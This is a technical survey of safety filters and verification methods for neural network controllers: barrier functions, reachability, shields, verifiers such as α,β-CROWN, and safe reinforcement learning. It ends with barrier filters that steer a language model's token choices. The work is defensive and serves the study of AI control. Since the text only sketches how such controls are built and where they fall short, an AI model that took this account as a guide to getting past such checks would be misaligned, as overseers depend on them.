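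In the 41-metre case, Simplex switches to full braking when the neural network's command is to hold 20 m/s for another tenth of a second. An optimising filter instead searches for a plan and brakes at about 2.5 m/s² for this step, which is just enough to keep a stop possible. Its first intervention is milder than Simplex's but comes no earlier, and it then has to brake fully all the way to the wall.

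The length of the filter's plan also limits what the car can do. If the terminal set contains only states in which the car is parked and the plan covers three seconds, the car can never exceed 15 m/s, even with a kilometre of clear road ahead, because it could not stop from a higher speed in that time. The designer can lengthen the plan, which takes more computing at every step, or enlarge the terminal set, which takes more analysis beforehand. Hobbs and colleagues add that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise and model errors.

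*Tube-based* filters allow for disturbances by planning with a safety margin around the predicted path. If the designer can prove the car will never stray more than two metres from the plan, every plan must stop at least two metres from the wall. Hsu and colleagues warn that the optimisation can be slow for systems with many variables or complicated constraints.

Predictive filters work well in unmapped surroundings. Hsu and colleagues consider a robot exploring an unfamiliar but static building. The filter allows an action only if the robot could then stop within the space its sensors have confirmed to be empty. That space can only grow as the robot explores, so a valid stopping plan remains valid. A grid computed beforehand would be of little use, because the locations of the walls were not yet known.

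### Solving a game on a finite list of states

Many rules concern the order and timing of events, which a distance to a wall does not capture. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds each time it opens. They write such rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language with operators for "always", "next", "eventually" and "until". Their shields enforce *safety specifications*, which are rules whose violation always shows up after a finite number of steps. "The valve must eventually open" is not a safety specification, because a valve that has stayed closed so far could still open later.

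To build a shield, a program first translates the rule into a *safety automaton*, a small machine that tracks only the history relevant to the rule. In the valve example, it tracks whether the valve is closed or has been open for one, two, or at least three seconds. Closing the valve too early moves the automaton into a failure state.

The designer also supplies an *abstraction* of the plant, a simplified description with finitely many states. It must include everything the real plant might do, but it can include more. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) describes how to combine this abstraction with the automaton to form a game in which each state pairs a plant state with an automaton state. The controller plays against the environment and wins if the game never reaches a failure state.

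In a simple example, a shield for the car makes one decision per second. The speeds are 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 m/s, each action changes the speed by 5 m/s or leaves it the same, and the distance to the wall is recorded only in 10-metre bands. The program starts with every state in which the car has not crashed, then removes any state from which the car might crash within one second whichever action it takes. It next removes any state from which the car might enter a removed state whichever action it takes, and repeats this step until there is nothing left to remove. At 20 m/s, the first round removes all distances below 20 metres. The next three rounds raise this limit to 40, 50 and 60 metres, and the fifth removes nothing. The remaining states form the *winning region*, which corresponds to the largest safe set for this simplified car.

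The real car needs only 40 metres to stop. The shield requires 60 because it tracks the distance only to within a band, and each step is calculated from the worst position in that band. One-metre bands reduce the requirement to 42 metres but make the list of states ten times as long. The list also grows exponentially with the number of variables, as a grid does.

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before the learning controller, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, where it replaces unsafe choices. In both positions, the shield interferes only when an action could lead out of the winning region. The computation it needs depends on the rule and the abstraction, not on parts of the plant that the rule does not concern. A shield for the car needs the distance and speed, but it can ignore the camera images that the neural network uses.

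### Comparing the four methods

The table gives each filter the same situation, a car 60 metres from the wall at 20 m/s whose controller asks to accelerate.

| | Barrier function | Reachability | Predictive filter | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Brakes at 2.5 m/s² if α = 0.5 | Passes the request | Passes the request if the plan is long enough to stop | Brakes at 5 m/s² with 10-metre bands |
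| What makes it too restrictive | A small α or a small safe set | Nothing, if V is exact | A short plan or a poor backup manoeuvre | A coarse abstraction |
| Work in advance | Finding h | Computing V at every grid point | Finding a small terminal set | Solving the game |
| Work at each step | A small quadratic program | Looking up V | A simulation or an optimisation | Looking up the permitted actions |
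| Intervention | Gradual | Abrupt, with possible chatter | Abrupt if it switches, milder if it optimises | A jump between listed actions |
| Hardest part | A valid h with limited actuators | More than about six variables | Finishing the computation in time | An abstraction that is faithful but small |

Hobbs and colleagues compared switching and barrier filters on a simulated car that starts at rest and tries to accelerate into a wall. They ran each filter in two versions, one given the safe set in advance and one that simulated a backup manoeuvre instead. The two versions behaved almost identically, so simulating the manoeuvre was a good substitute for knowing the safe set. The barrier filters were smoother and slightly more cautious than the switching filters. Simulation ought to do well in this test, however, because the car has only two state variables and its best manoeuvre is obvious.

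Designers can also combine the methods. When V is smooth enough, it is a valid barrier function, so they can compute it by reachability and then use it in the quadratic program. This gives them the largest safe set and lets the filter intervene gradually. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes *control barrier value functions*, which include the permitted rate of decrease in the reachability calculation from the start. Combining the methods does not reduce the size of the grid.

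Hsu and colleagues prove that such combinations are possible because safety filters share a common structure. Each has a fallback, a check that the fallback will still work after the proposed action, and some way of changing actions that fail the check. The step-by-step argument for Simplex therefore covers all of them. In a barrier filter, nobody programs the fallback separately. It is whatever action raises h fastest, which for the car is full braking, and the filter always keeps that action available even though it may never use it.

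## Proving properties of the neural network controller itself

Engineers put a filter behind a neural network because they have proved nothing about the network. If they could prove that it always stops the car short of the wall, they would not need a fallback to overrule it while it drives. Some researchers therefore try to verify the network directly, together with a model of the plant.

Unlike a filter's proof, a direct proof covers one particular network, so engineers have to repeat it whenever they retrain. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on how large a network and how complicated a plant the tools can handle.

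### Inequalities that must hold at every state

The barrier filter kept the car's acceleration at or below −a + aαh/v. Removing the filter requires a proof that the network's own output π(d, v) stays within this limit at every state where h ≥ 0 and the car is moving towards the wall. If it does, the safe set is forward invariant under the network alone.

Many controllers also have to bring the plant to a target state x\* and keep it there, as a drone does when it hovers. The standard certificate for this is a *Lyapunov function*, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. It is a function V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step:

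V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x),

where x⁺ is the next state and κ is a number between 0 and 1. V behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction, which drains away until the pendulum hangs still. With κ = 0.1, V falls below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps. A Lyapunov function can prove safety as well, because a system that starts with V below some level ρ can never rise above it.

A proof of such an inequality has to cover a continuum of states. Testing it at a million states isn't enough, because it could fail at a state between them. The inequality may also contain two neural networks, the controller and the certificate, as well as the equations of the plant.

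### Bounding the output over a whole region

Verifiers cover the infinitely many states in a region by computing bounds. If a program can show that an expression is at least 0.1 everywhere in a region, the expression is positive at every state there, including those nobody tested. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use α,β-CROWN, one of the leading verifiers, for control. Users write the whole expression as a *computation graph*, a chain of elementary operations such as addition, multiplication, sine and ReLU. The controller, the plant and the certificate all go into the same graph.

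A toy example shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose the state x must stay between −1 and 1, and a network with two ReLUs moves it at each step to

x⁺ = x − 0.5(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)).

For any x, the bracket equals x, so x⁺ is x/2 and the system never leaves [−1, 1]. This is easy to see with two units but not with thousands, so a verifier works through the operations one at a time.

The simplest method passes intervals through the graph. If x is in [−1, 1], each ReLU outputs something in [0, 1], and their difference is in [−1, 1]. Half of that is in [−0.5, 0.5], and subtracting it from x gives [−1.5, 1.5]. This interval extends beyond the limits, so the proof fails. Reaching 1.5 would require x to be 1 in one part of the formula and −1 in another. Harapanahalli and colleagues describe this as the dependency problem, in which the method treats each appearance of a variable as a separate variable.

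Splitting the region tightens the bounds. For x in [0, 1], the second ReLU is always zero and the bracket is in [0, 1], so x⁺ is in [−0.5, 1]. For x in [−1, 0], the same steps give [−1, 0.5]. These bounds are still looser than the true range of [−0.5, 0.5], but both lie inside [−1, 1], which proves that the system never leaves that interval.

α,β-CROWN also replaces intervals with straight lines, so that it keeps track of how each quantity depends on x. If the input y of a ReLU can lie anywhere from l to u, with l negative and u positive, then

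s·y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

for any slope s between 0 and 1. In the toy example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is 0.5y + 0.5. Substituting the lower line for ReLU(x) and the upper line for ReLU(−x) gives

x⁺ ≤ (0.75 − 0.5s)x + 0.25.

With s = 0, the right-hand side is at most 1, which is just enough for the proof. With s = 1, it is at most 0.5, which is the exact answer, and the program finds it without splitting anything. The lower bound works the same way. The α in the program's name refers to its search for good slopes. In a deep network, the program starts at the output and substitutes such lines layer by layer until only the input remains, which takes about as long as computing a gradient.

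For realistic systems the lines are often too loose, so the program combines them with splitting in a method called *branch-and-bound*. It computes a bound on each box of states, discards the boxes where the bound proves the claim, cuts the others in two and repeats. The bounds are tighter on smaller boxes because more ReLUs are always on or always off, and curves such as the sine are closer to straight lines. A graphics processor can work on tens of thousands of boxes at once. The program can also split on whether an individual ReLU is on or off, and the β refers to how it includes that information in the bounds.

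The verifier computes bounds and also searches for a state that violates the claim. It can end with a proof, a counterexample, or a timeout. If it times out, the controller may still be safe.

### From boxes to safe sets

The verifier works on boxes, but the set V < ρ that a Lyapunov function keeps invariant is usually curved. Li and colleagues warn that requiring V to decrease over the whole surrounding box will often fail even when the certificate is valid. They instead ask the verifier to prove that, for every state x in the box, V(x) ≥ ρ, or V decreases as required and the next state is still in the box. By induction, a system that starts in the box with V < ρ then stays in the box with V < ρ.

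At the target, V and its decrease are both zero, so even slightly loose bounds would make the proof fail. Users therefore tend to exclude a small region around the target. They prove that the system reaches this region and stays near the target, but not that it settles exactly at the target.

The same program can check a neural network barrier function without any particular controller, by showing that at every safe state some admissible control satisfies the barrier condition. If the control enters the equations linearly and its limits form a polytope (a shape with flat sides), the program only has to try the corners. The verified function can then serve as the hardest part of a safety filter, and the complex controller can be left unverified.

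### Training the controller and its certificate together

A network trained only for performance may have no valid certificate, or none that a verifier can confirm, so researchers often train the controller and the certificate together.

*Counterexample-guided synthesis* alternates between training the networks to satisfy the inequalities at sampled states and using a verifier to search for a state that violates them. If the verifier finds one, that state joins the training data and the networks train again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no violation remains. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) start with 30,000 samples and allow up to 100 rounds. They add 20 slightly shifted copies of each counterexample, since a network that fails at one state probably fails nearby too.

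This loop is not guaranteed to finish. Li and colleagues say it typically needs carefully chosen starting weights, and that the final network may still be hard to verify. A network can satisfy an inequality everywhere, but by such a small margin that the verifier must divide the region into a huge number of boxes to confirm it.

*Certified training* is meant to avoid this by training on the verifier's bound. The bound comes from ordinary arithmetic on the network's weights, so a computer can calculate how each weight affects it. The training program divides the region into boxes and adds a penalty for every box where the bound fails to prove the inequality. It splits any box that remains unproved and continues. This favours networks that are easy to verify as well as correct. Li and colleagues report that, for a quadrotor drone moving in a vertical plane, a network trained this way took a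 fifth as long to verify as one trained with counterexamples.

### Contraction metrics

A Lyapunov function proves that a system converges to one target, but a delivery drone flies a different route every time. A *contraction metric* covers many routes at once. It is a way of measuring distance between states, chosen so that the distance between any two trajectories shrinks at a steady rate:

distance at time t ≤ e^(−ct) × distance at the start.

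If one of the two trajectories is the planned route, a drone that starts slightly off the route will converge to it. The inequality holds only if both trajectories, and the shortest path between them, stay inside the region where the proof applies.

Harapanahalli and colleagues trained a controller and a metric for their ten-variable quadrotor, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Their certified training started with a small region and enlarged it in 100 stages. The contraction condition requires that a 10 × 10 matrix never stretch any direction. Once the program has an interval for each of the matrix's 100 entries, checking every combination of end points would mean testing more than 10³⁰ matrices, but a theorem from 1994 reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

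They also rewrote the condition to limit the dependency problem. In their one-variable example, the standard formula gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5, while an algebraically equal version gives −5 to 0. Contraction requires a value that is never positive, so only the rewritten formula proves it. Both formulas give the same number at any single state.

The certified region is large, extending 10 metres from the centre in each direction and including tilts of up to 22.5 degrees. However, the method does not enforce limits on the control inputs, and contraction does not guarantee that the drone stays inside the region. In simulations, some trajectories left the region, although they returned and converged to the planned route.

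### What the tools can verify now

Researchers compare tools on shared problems to find out how well verification scales. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, tested their new verifier, CLIPPER, on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for neural network control systems. CLIPPER applies branch-and-bound to the controller and plant together over a fixed number of time steps. The requirement did not hold in four of the problems. CLIPPER proved it in six of the other eight, and no competing tool solved a problem that CLIPPER could not.

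It was also much faster than the two earlier tools most like it. On a car model with four state variables and a controller with a single layer of 500 ReLUs, it took 79 seconds, while one of the earlier tools took about 66 minutes and the other about four and a half hours. CORA, a different type of verifier, took 13 seconds. All six tools failed on the remaining two problems, a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a spacecraft with four.

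These proofs cover only a few seconds of operation. The cruise-control proof, for example, shows that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes. Proofs with Lyapunov functions have no time limit, but they seem harder to obtain. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) verifies controllers for systems with two to eight state variables. The hardest check was whether the Lyapunov function V decreases despite a limited disturbance. On a fast graphics card, this took under a second for a pendulum with two variables and 9.5 hours for a robot arm with eight.

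| Source | System | State variables | Controller's hidden layers | Time | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akinwande and colleagues | Cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 | 0.5 s | Safe distance for 5 s |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Simple car model | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | 79 s | Reaching a goal within 10 s |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | Not solved | – |
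| Wei and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1 layer of 32 | 8.4 min | Decrease of V, no time limit |
| Wei and colleagues | Robot arm | 8 | 1 layer of 32 | 9.5 h | Decrease of V, no time limit |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Quadrotor | 10 | 2 layers of 32 | 10.7 min, with training | Contraction within a region |

The times are not directly comparable, because the hardware and the claims differ. Harapanahalli and colleagues handled more variables than Wei and colleagues in far less time, but they did not prove invariance.

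The size of the verified region also matters. For a pole balanced on a cart, Wei and colleagues' verified safe set fills about 5% of the range of states they considered, which is still 28 times as much as they obtained with a standard linear controller. For the pendulum, the safe set fills over 70%.

### Why the number of state variables matters so much

The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does with a grid. In Wei and colleagues' worst-case analysis of a system with eight variables, doubling the precision of the bounds multiplies the number of boxes by 256 if the bounds use only how fast the function can change, and by 16 if they also use how sharply it can curve. To bound the curvature, they used *Lipschitz networks*, whose output can change only by a limited amount for a given change in input. They accept that such networks can represent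 less varied behaviour. Halving the permitted rate of change for the arm's Lyapunov function shortened the check from 9.5 hours to about five.

General-purpose tools can have trouble with the same problems. When Wei and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on the decrease condition, it produced numerical or internal errors on five of their six systems. They were testing a rival to their own method, but the result suggests that a tool may not return an answer even when the condition can be expressed in it.

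How a network is trained can affect verification time as much as its size does. Two of the competition problems use the same robot and network architecture, but the networks were trained differently. CLIPPER took 865 seconds to verify the network with ordinary training and 106 seconds to verify the one trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input. CORA's time fell from 265 seconds to 7. This supports the idea behind certified training, that developers can make a network easier to verify without making it smaller.

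### Cameras, robot policies and language models

Controllers that use images are much harder to verify. Akinwande and colleagues also studied a car that uses a camera to brake for a stopped obstacle. The car's state is only its distance from the obstacle and its speed, as in the example of the car and the wall, but its controller is a convolutional network, a type designed for images. A second network stands in for the camera by generating an image for each distance.

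Earlier researchers had divided the states into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided, meaning they had found neither a proof of safety nor a crash in simulation. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, so more than a quarter of all the cells remain undecided. Without analysing the network, one of its methods shows that some cells are safe because drag slows the car even if the controller never brakes. The experiments took 120 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. A proof would cover only images that the second network can generate.

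The controllers in current robots are far larger. The largest controller that CLIPPER verified in the 12 competition problems has three layers of 100 ReLUs, with about 21,000 adjustable numbers. OpenVLA, a 2024 robot policy that follows written instructions using camera images, has about seven billion, more than 300,000 times as many. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion.

In the small problems, the equations of the plant were a bigger obstacle than the size of the network. They caused most of the looseness, so CLIPPER never chose to split on an individual unit in its tests. In the first pass over the problem with 500 ReLUs, only seven units could be either on or off. These benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform on a very large network. Other tools handle bigger networks when they check a single decision without a plant.

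α,β-CROWN accepts the operations used in transformers, so a language model can in principle be written as a computation graph. A useful proof would also need a formula for the outputs to rule out and a model of whatever the text affects. For a robot arm, physics supplies the model and a distance can supply the formula.

### Certifying a large system piece by piece

Some large systems consist of many small parts that affect only their neighbours. A line of ten vehicles, each with a speed and a gap to the vehicle ahead, has 20 state variables, which is too many for one proof with these methods. Zhou and colleagues instead give each vehicle or robot its own Lyapunov and barrier functions, so each check involves only that vehicle or robot and its neighbours.

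The individual proofs have to fit together. Suppose two robots have Lyapunov functions V₁ and V₂ that satisfy

dV₁/dt ≤ −2V₁ + V₂ and dV₂/dt ≤ V₁ − 2V₂.

Each robot can disturb the other, so V₁ may rise for a while if V₂ is large. But adding the inequalities shows that V₁ + V₂ falls at a rate of at least V₁ + V₂, so both robots converge to their targets. If the disturbance terms were 3V₂ and 3V₁, the inequalities would allow the total to grow. Zhou and colleagues' general condition is that the matrix of these coefficients has no negative off-diagonal entries and that all its eigenvalues have negative real parts.

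The safety condition is similar. It limits how fast each robot's barrier function can fall, based on the function's current value, and the neighbours' values can only tighten that limit. If one robot's value reaches zero while the others' are still non-negative, that value cannot fall any further, so no robot leaves its safe set.

Zhou and colleagues simulated four robots moving in formation past obstacles, and a line of one lead vehicle and three followers. Their theorem allows a certificate to be reused in a new system without verifying it again if each member of the new system corresponds to a different member of the verified one, with the same dynamics and the same pattern of neighbours. They want to reuse certificates from small systems in larger ones, but the theorem as stated covers only new systems with no more members than the original. To extend a proof from four vehicles to 40,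 someone would still have to show that the larger matrix meets the eigenvalue condition.

The approach suits traffic and robot teams better than a single machine whose parts strongly affect one another. In a robot arm, moving one joint changes the forces on the others, and this coupling may be too strong for the joints' separate certificates to be combined into one for the whole arm.

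## Building the constraint into the controller and its training

Direct proofs so far cover only small networks, so most learned controllers that need a guarantee still get one from a filter. A third group of researchers keeps the filter's mathematics but argues that engineers should train the network and filter together, because a network trained without the filter works poorly with it.

Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, trained a network to drive a simulated wheeled robot past three obstacles to a goal, and corrected its commands only after training. The robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal. This can happen even if every correction is the smallest one that avoids a collision. When the network's command points straight through an obstacle, the closest permitted command may be to stand still in front of it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable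 Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions*, call such corrections myopic. In their simulations, controllers trained with a built-in safety layer performed better than a controller with a separate filter.

### Projecting the output onto the permitted actions

The usual remedy is a last layer that replaces the network's output with the closest permitted action, an operation called *projection*. Suppose the car is 60 metres from the wall and moving at 20 m/s. With α = 0.5, the barrier condition requires u ≤ −2.5, and the brakes allow nothing below −5. If the earlier layers compute u = 1, which would accelerate the car, the candidates for replacing it are the two limits, −2.5 and −5. Both are permitted, and the last layer outputs −2.5 because it is closer to 1. If the earlier layers compute −3, the last layer leaves it unchanged because it is already permitted.

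With several controls, the limits become linear inequalities. *HardNet* (2024) gives a formula for the projection, so no optimiser has to run, but the formula works only if the inequalities are independent of one another. Zhao and colleagues' layer removes this restriction. It computes a candidate for each combination of limits, discards those that break any other limit, and outputs the remaining candidate closest to the original control values. Ten inequalities and three controls give 175 combinations, and in the worst case the number grows exponentially with the number of inequalities.

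In any single state, such a layer does what a filter would do. The difference is that during training the program measures the error after the projection, so the earlier layers learn from the action the robot actually takes. As with a filter, the guarantee holds whatever those layers compute, as long as some action satisfies the inequalities.

The earlier layers can even be a transformer. The constraint layer still ensures that its answers are permitted, but they may be poor. Zhao and colleagues tested a transformer with this layer on 1,000 small optimisation problems, and it satisfied every constraint. However, its average score was −0.158, compared with −0.349 for a conventional optimiser (lower is better). An ordinary network with the same layer reached −0.343 and took 1.3 seconds, compared with the optimiser's 26.

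### Learning how cautious to be

*BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of training a barrier condition inside a network. The network's last layer is the barrier filter's quadratic program. A computer can calculate how a slight change to any number in the program would affect its solution, so training can adjust those numbers, including α, along with the rest of the network. The earlier layers use the network's observations to output a proposed action and a positive factor that multiplies α.

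For the car at 60 metres, raising α from 0.5 to 2 lets it accelerate at up to 5 m/s² instead of having to brake. The network can therefore learn to act cautiously in some situations and boldly in others. The guarantee holds whatever α it chooses, because h is zero on the boundary of the safe set, so αh is zero there too.

Xiao and colleagues tested the layer on simulated cars merging from two roads. Each car had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the one in front. The network imitated an optimal controller, but computed its answer in less than a hundredth of a second, while the controller took 30 seconds. In another test, a robot drove around an obstacle with a radius of six metres. BarrierNet kept closer to the demonstrated path than a network with a fixed barrier filter, which swung wider than necessary. When the researchers enlarged the obstacle after training, both of these networks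 still avoided it, while a plain network drove into it.

In the merging test, though, the gap sometimes fell slightly below 1.8 seconds. The demonstrations ran right along the limit, and the guarantee assumes the controller acts continuously, but the program acted only at intervals. The designer also has to fix the number of constraints before training. *Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out that BarrierNet can't handle plants whose equations of motion are not linear in the control.

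### Safe-by-design controllers

*Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, May 2026), from the *CAffNet* team, combines the two ideas. One network proposes an action, a second outputs the factor for α, and the projection formula enforces the resulting limits. The controller no longer solves a quadratic program while it runs.

Their main test used a simulated point robot that sets its own velocity and has to pass three obstacles. The cost in the table measures how far the executed commands were from those of a simple controller that ignores the obstacles.

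| Controller | Cost | Running time | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic program, α = 0.1 | 1,095 | 14.5 s | None |
| Quadratic program, α = 10 | 379 | 13.6 s | None |
| Learned α with projection | 226 | 11.3 s | None |
| Network with penalties only | 19 million | 0.44 s | 2.7% |

The gain in speed is modest. The new controller took about 17% less time than the better of the two programs, and about 26 times as long as the network with no safety layer. The reduction in cost is larger but less certain, because the cost varied between the five training runs with a standard deviation of 95. Some of the reduction also comes from adjusting α rather than from training. An older method, in which the quadratic program adjusts α at each step, cut the cost of the badly tuned filter from 1,095 to 574 without training.

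Zhao and colleagues also shortened the projection by considering only single limits and the largest combinations of limits. This saved time on a simulated aircraft with three controls, which stayed out of forbidden airspace as required. It could not save time on the point robot, because with two controls there are no combinations of intermediate size to skip. The team has not yet tried the controllers on a physical machine.

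### Learning through a projection

A drawback of training through a projection is that a nearly right request can earn no more reward than one that is far off. For the car, every request above −2.5 produces the same braking, so requests of −2.4 and 1 lead to the same motion and the same reward. The output's derivative with respect to the request is zero in that range.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. The researchers compared building the projection into the network with a simpler option, leaving the filter outside and treating it as part of the plant during training. The best achievable performance is the same either way, but with a learning algorithm that picks a single action for each state, several runs with the built-in projection failed to converge. Leaving the filter outside did clearly better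 in three of the four tasks. With an algorithm that learns a randomised policy, the two options are mathematically identical.

Most of the trouble disappeared when the researchers penalised the network for the distance between the proposed and the executed action. With this penalty, the built-in projection matched or beat the external filter, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computation. The researchers used a general-purpose optimiser and expect faster layers to narrow this gap. These results support training a controller together with its filter, but they give much weaker support for putting the filter inside the network.

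### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem behind the safe-by-design controllers requires a valid barrier function. Finding one is the hard part of designing a barrier filter, and joint training doesn't make it easier.

The theorem also assumes that in every state, at least one action satisfies all the limits. For the car this is true for any positive α, because full braking always satisfies them. For other plants, a barrier function that is valid with one α may leave no permitted action with a smaller one, so whether the assumption holds can depend on what the second network has learned. A digital controller also needs an upper limit on α, which a continuous-time theorem doesn't impose.

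For many robots, nobody has a valid barrier function. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train a group of networks to predict whether a four-legged robot will stay on its feet for the next half second, and use the prediction in place of h. In simulation, their robot coped with pushes and rough ground better than one with no filter or one with a learned barrier function. But the layer relaxes its constraint when the networks' predictions differ. At a certain level of difference it makes only half the correction it otherwise would, and the predictions differ most in unfamiliar situations. Relaxing the constraint may be sensible when the prediction is unreliable, but it means the layer no longer guarantees that the constraint holds.

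### Filtering actions only during training

A network that learns to respect the constraint may not need the filter after training. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) filters every action during training and reduces the reward whenever the filter intervenes. Suppose a robot is half a metre from an obstacle and α = 1, so it may approach at no more than 0.5 m/s. If the network proposes 1 m/s, the filter slows the robot to 0.5 m/s. Before the designer's weighting, the reward falls by 0.5 for exceeding the limit and, with the paper's settings, by another 0.63 for the difference between the two speeds.

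They tested the method in 1,000 random simulated environments, where a point robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or a wall.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Reward term only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The network trained with the filter alone did worse once the filter was removed than a network that had never had one, because it had learned to rely on the corrections, which is consistent with action aliasing. Nearly all of the lasting improvement came from the reward term, since the difference between 92.7% and 91.9% could be due to chance over 1,000 trials. The filter still sped up learning and prevented violations during training. It helped more when the researchers added noise to the robot's motion, where the figures without a filter were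 91.7% and 87.6%.

The team then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation and ran it in the real world with no filter. It used a camera to locate obstacles and steered clear of them even when commanded to walk into them. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high without seeing them, relying on its joint sensors. When controlled by a network trained without the barrier terms, the robot caught its feet on the same stairs and stumbled. Yang and colleagues prefer to leave the filter off on the real robot because its position estimates are noisy and its computing power is limited.

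The trained network can therefore work without the filter, but it fails more often. In the simulated test, it failed 73 times in 1,000 without the filter and 10 times with it. The paper's theorem doesn't apply to the network alone, because it assumes that the commands satisfy the barrier condition, which the filter ensures. The theorem also assumes a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity. Even when both assumptions hold, h can dip slightly below zero, by an amount that shrinks as the time steps get shorter. Proving the network safe would mean verifying it directly, which is difficult.

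### Limiting the average cost

*Constrained reinforcement learning* needs neither a barrier function nor the plant's equations, which makes it attractive for robots that are hard to model. It relies on the weakest kind of guarantee, a budget d for the expected cost of unsafe behaviour, and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward within that budget. A common method maximises

expected reward − λ(expected cost − d),

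and raises λ whenever the average cost exceeds the budget. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) instead limits the cost at every update of the policy, but in practice its networks satisfied the constraints only approximately.

Even if a policy met a limit on average cost exactly, individual runs could still fail. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy whose average cost is 10, within a budget of 25, although one run in ten has a cost of 100. A projection layer restricts every action, so good runs cannot offset a bad one in this way.

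They then measured the worst tenth of runs for five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks. The average cost of these runs was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, but most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average across all runs. The clearest example of a policy that was safe on average but not in its worst runs is Constrained Policy Optimization on the easiest task. Its cost averaged 19 across all runs and 139 in the worst tenth, though it barely performed the task.

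Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint, one of which gives the policy its remaining budget. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) describes this method as satisfying the constraint almost surely, meaning with probability one. In the navigation tests, the reward fell towards zero before any of the four brought the worst runs within budget. On two simulated running robots with a speed limit, however, several methods controlled the worst runs and kept the reward high. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the robots could often be safe and successful in the same run, whereas safe runs among dense hazards were rare or achieved little.

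Mestres and colleagues apply the barrier idea to training. At each update, they change the network's weights in the direction closest to the one that most improves the reward, subject to a limit on how fast the expected cost may approach its budget. They prove that, with high probability, every policy produced during training satisfies the constraint or comes close to doing so, which standard methods don't ensure. The proof requires the number of trial runs per update to grow slightly faster than the number of weights, which is demanding for a large network. They acknowledge that their experiments on real robots did not meet all of the theorem's assumptions.

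## Steering a language model's text generation with control theory

A barrier function for a robot depends on equations of motion that somebody has to derive or measure. For text generation, the equation of motion is much simpler, and it is exact. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it picks one and adds it to the text. If the state is the text so far, the next state is the same text with one more token. The language model is the controller, and the text is the plant, which is the control-theory term for the system being controlled.

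Defining the constraint is the difficult part, because no formula measures how offensive or dangerous a text is. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a *classifier*, on labelled examples and use its score as the margin h.

Other methods treat the language model itself as the plant. The state is the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally for each token, and the control is a small change to those numbers. Activations can help predict what a text will say before the words appear, but no simple equation describes how they change. A complete state would also include the activations for every earlier token, so it would grow with the text. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) keeps only the latest token's activations at one layer, so its state is incomplete.

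### Filtering the next token

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, placed a barrier filter between the probabilities and the choice of token. It passes a token only if

h(text with the token) ≥ γ × h(text so far),

where the designer chooses γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 the score only has to stay non-negative, and with γ = 1 it may never fall. This is the car's barrier condition in discrete time.

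Suppose the text so far scores 0.6 and γ = 0.5, so the next score must be at least 0.3. Three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and would bring the score to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 respectively. The filter removes the most likely token and rescales the other two to 60% and 40%. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that no other permitted set of probabilities is closer to the original in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The rescaling therefore serves the same purpose as the quadratic program in a robot's filter.

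Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested the filter on Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, aiming to keep its text positive. Their h was a sentiment classifier's score for "positive" minus the higher of its scores for "neutral" and "negative". They gave the model the first five tokens of each of 50 Reddit comments and let it add up to 30 more. They chose openings that scored as positive but that Llama tended to continue less positively.

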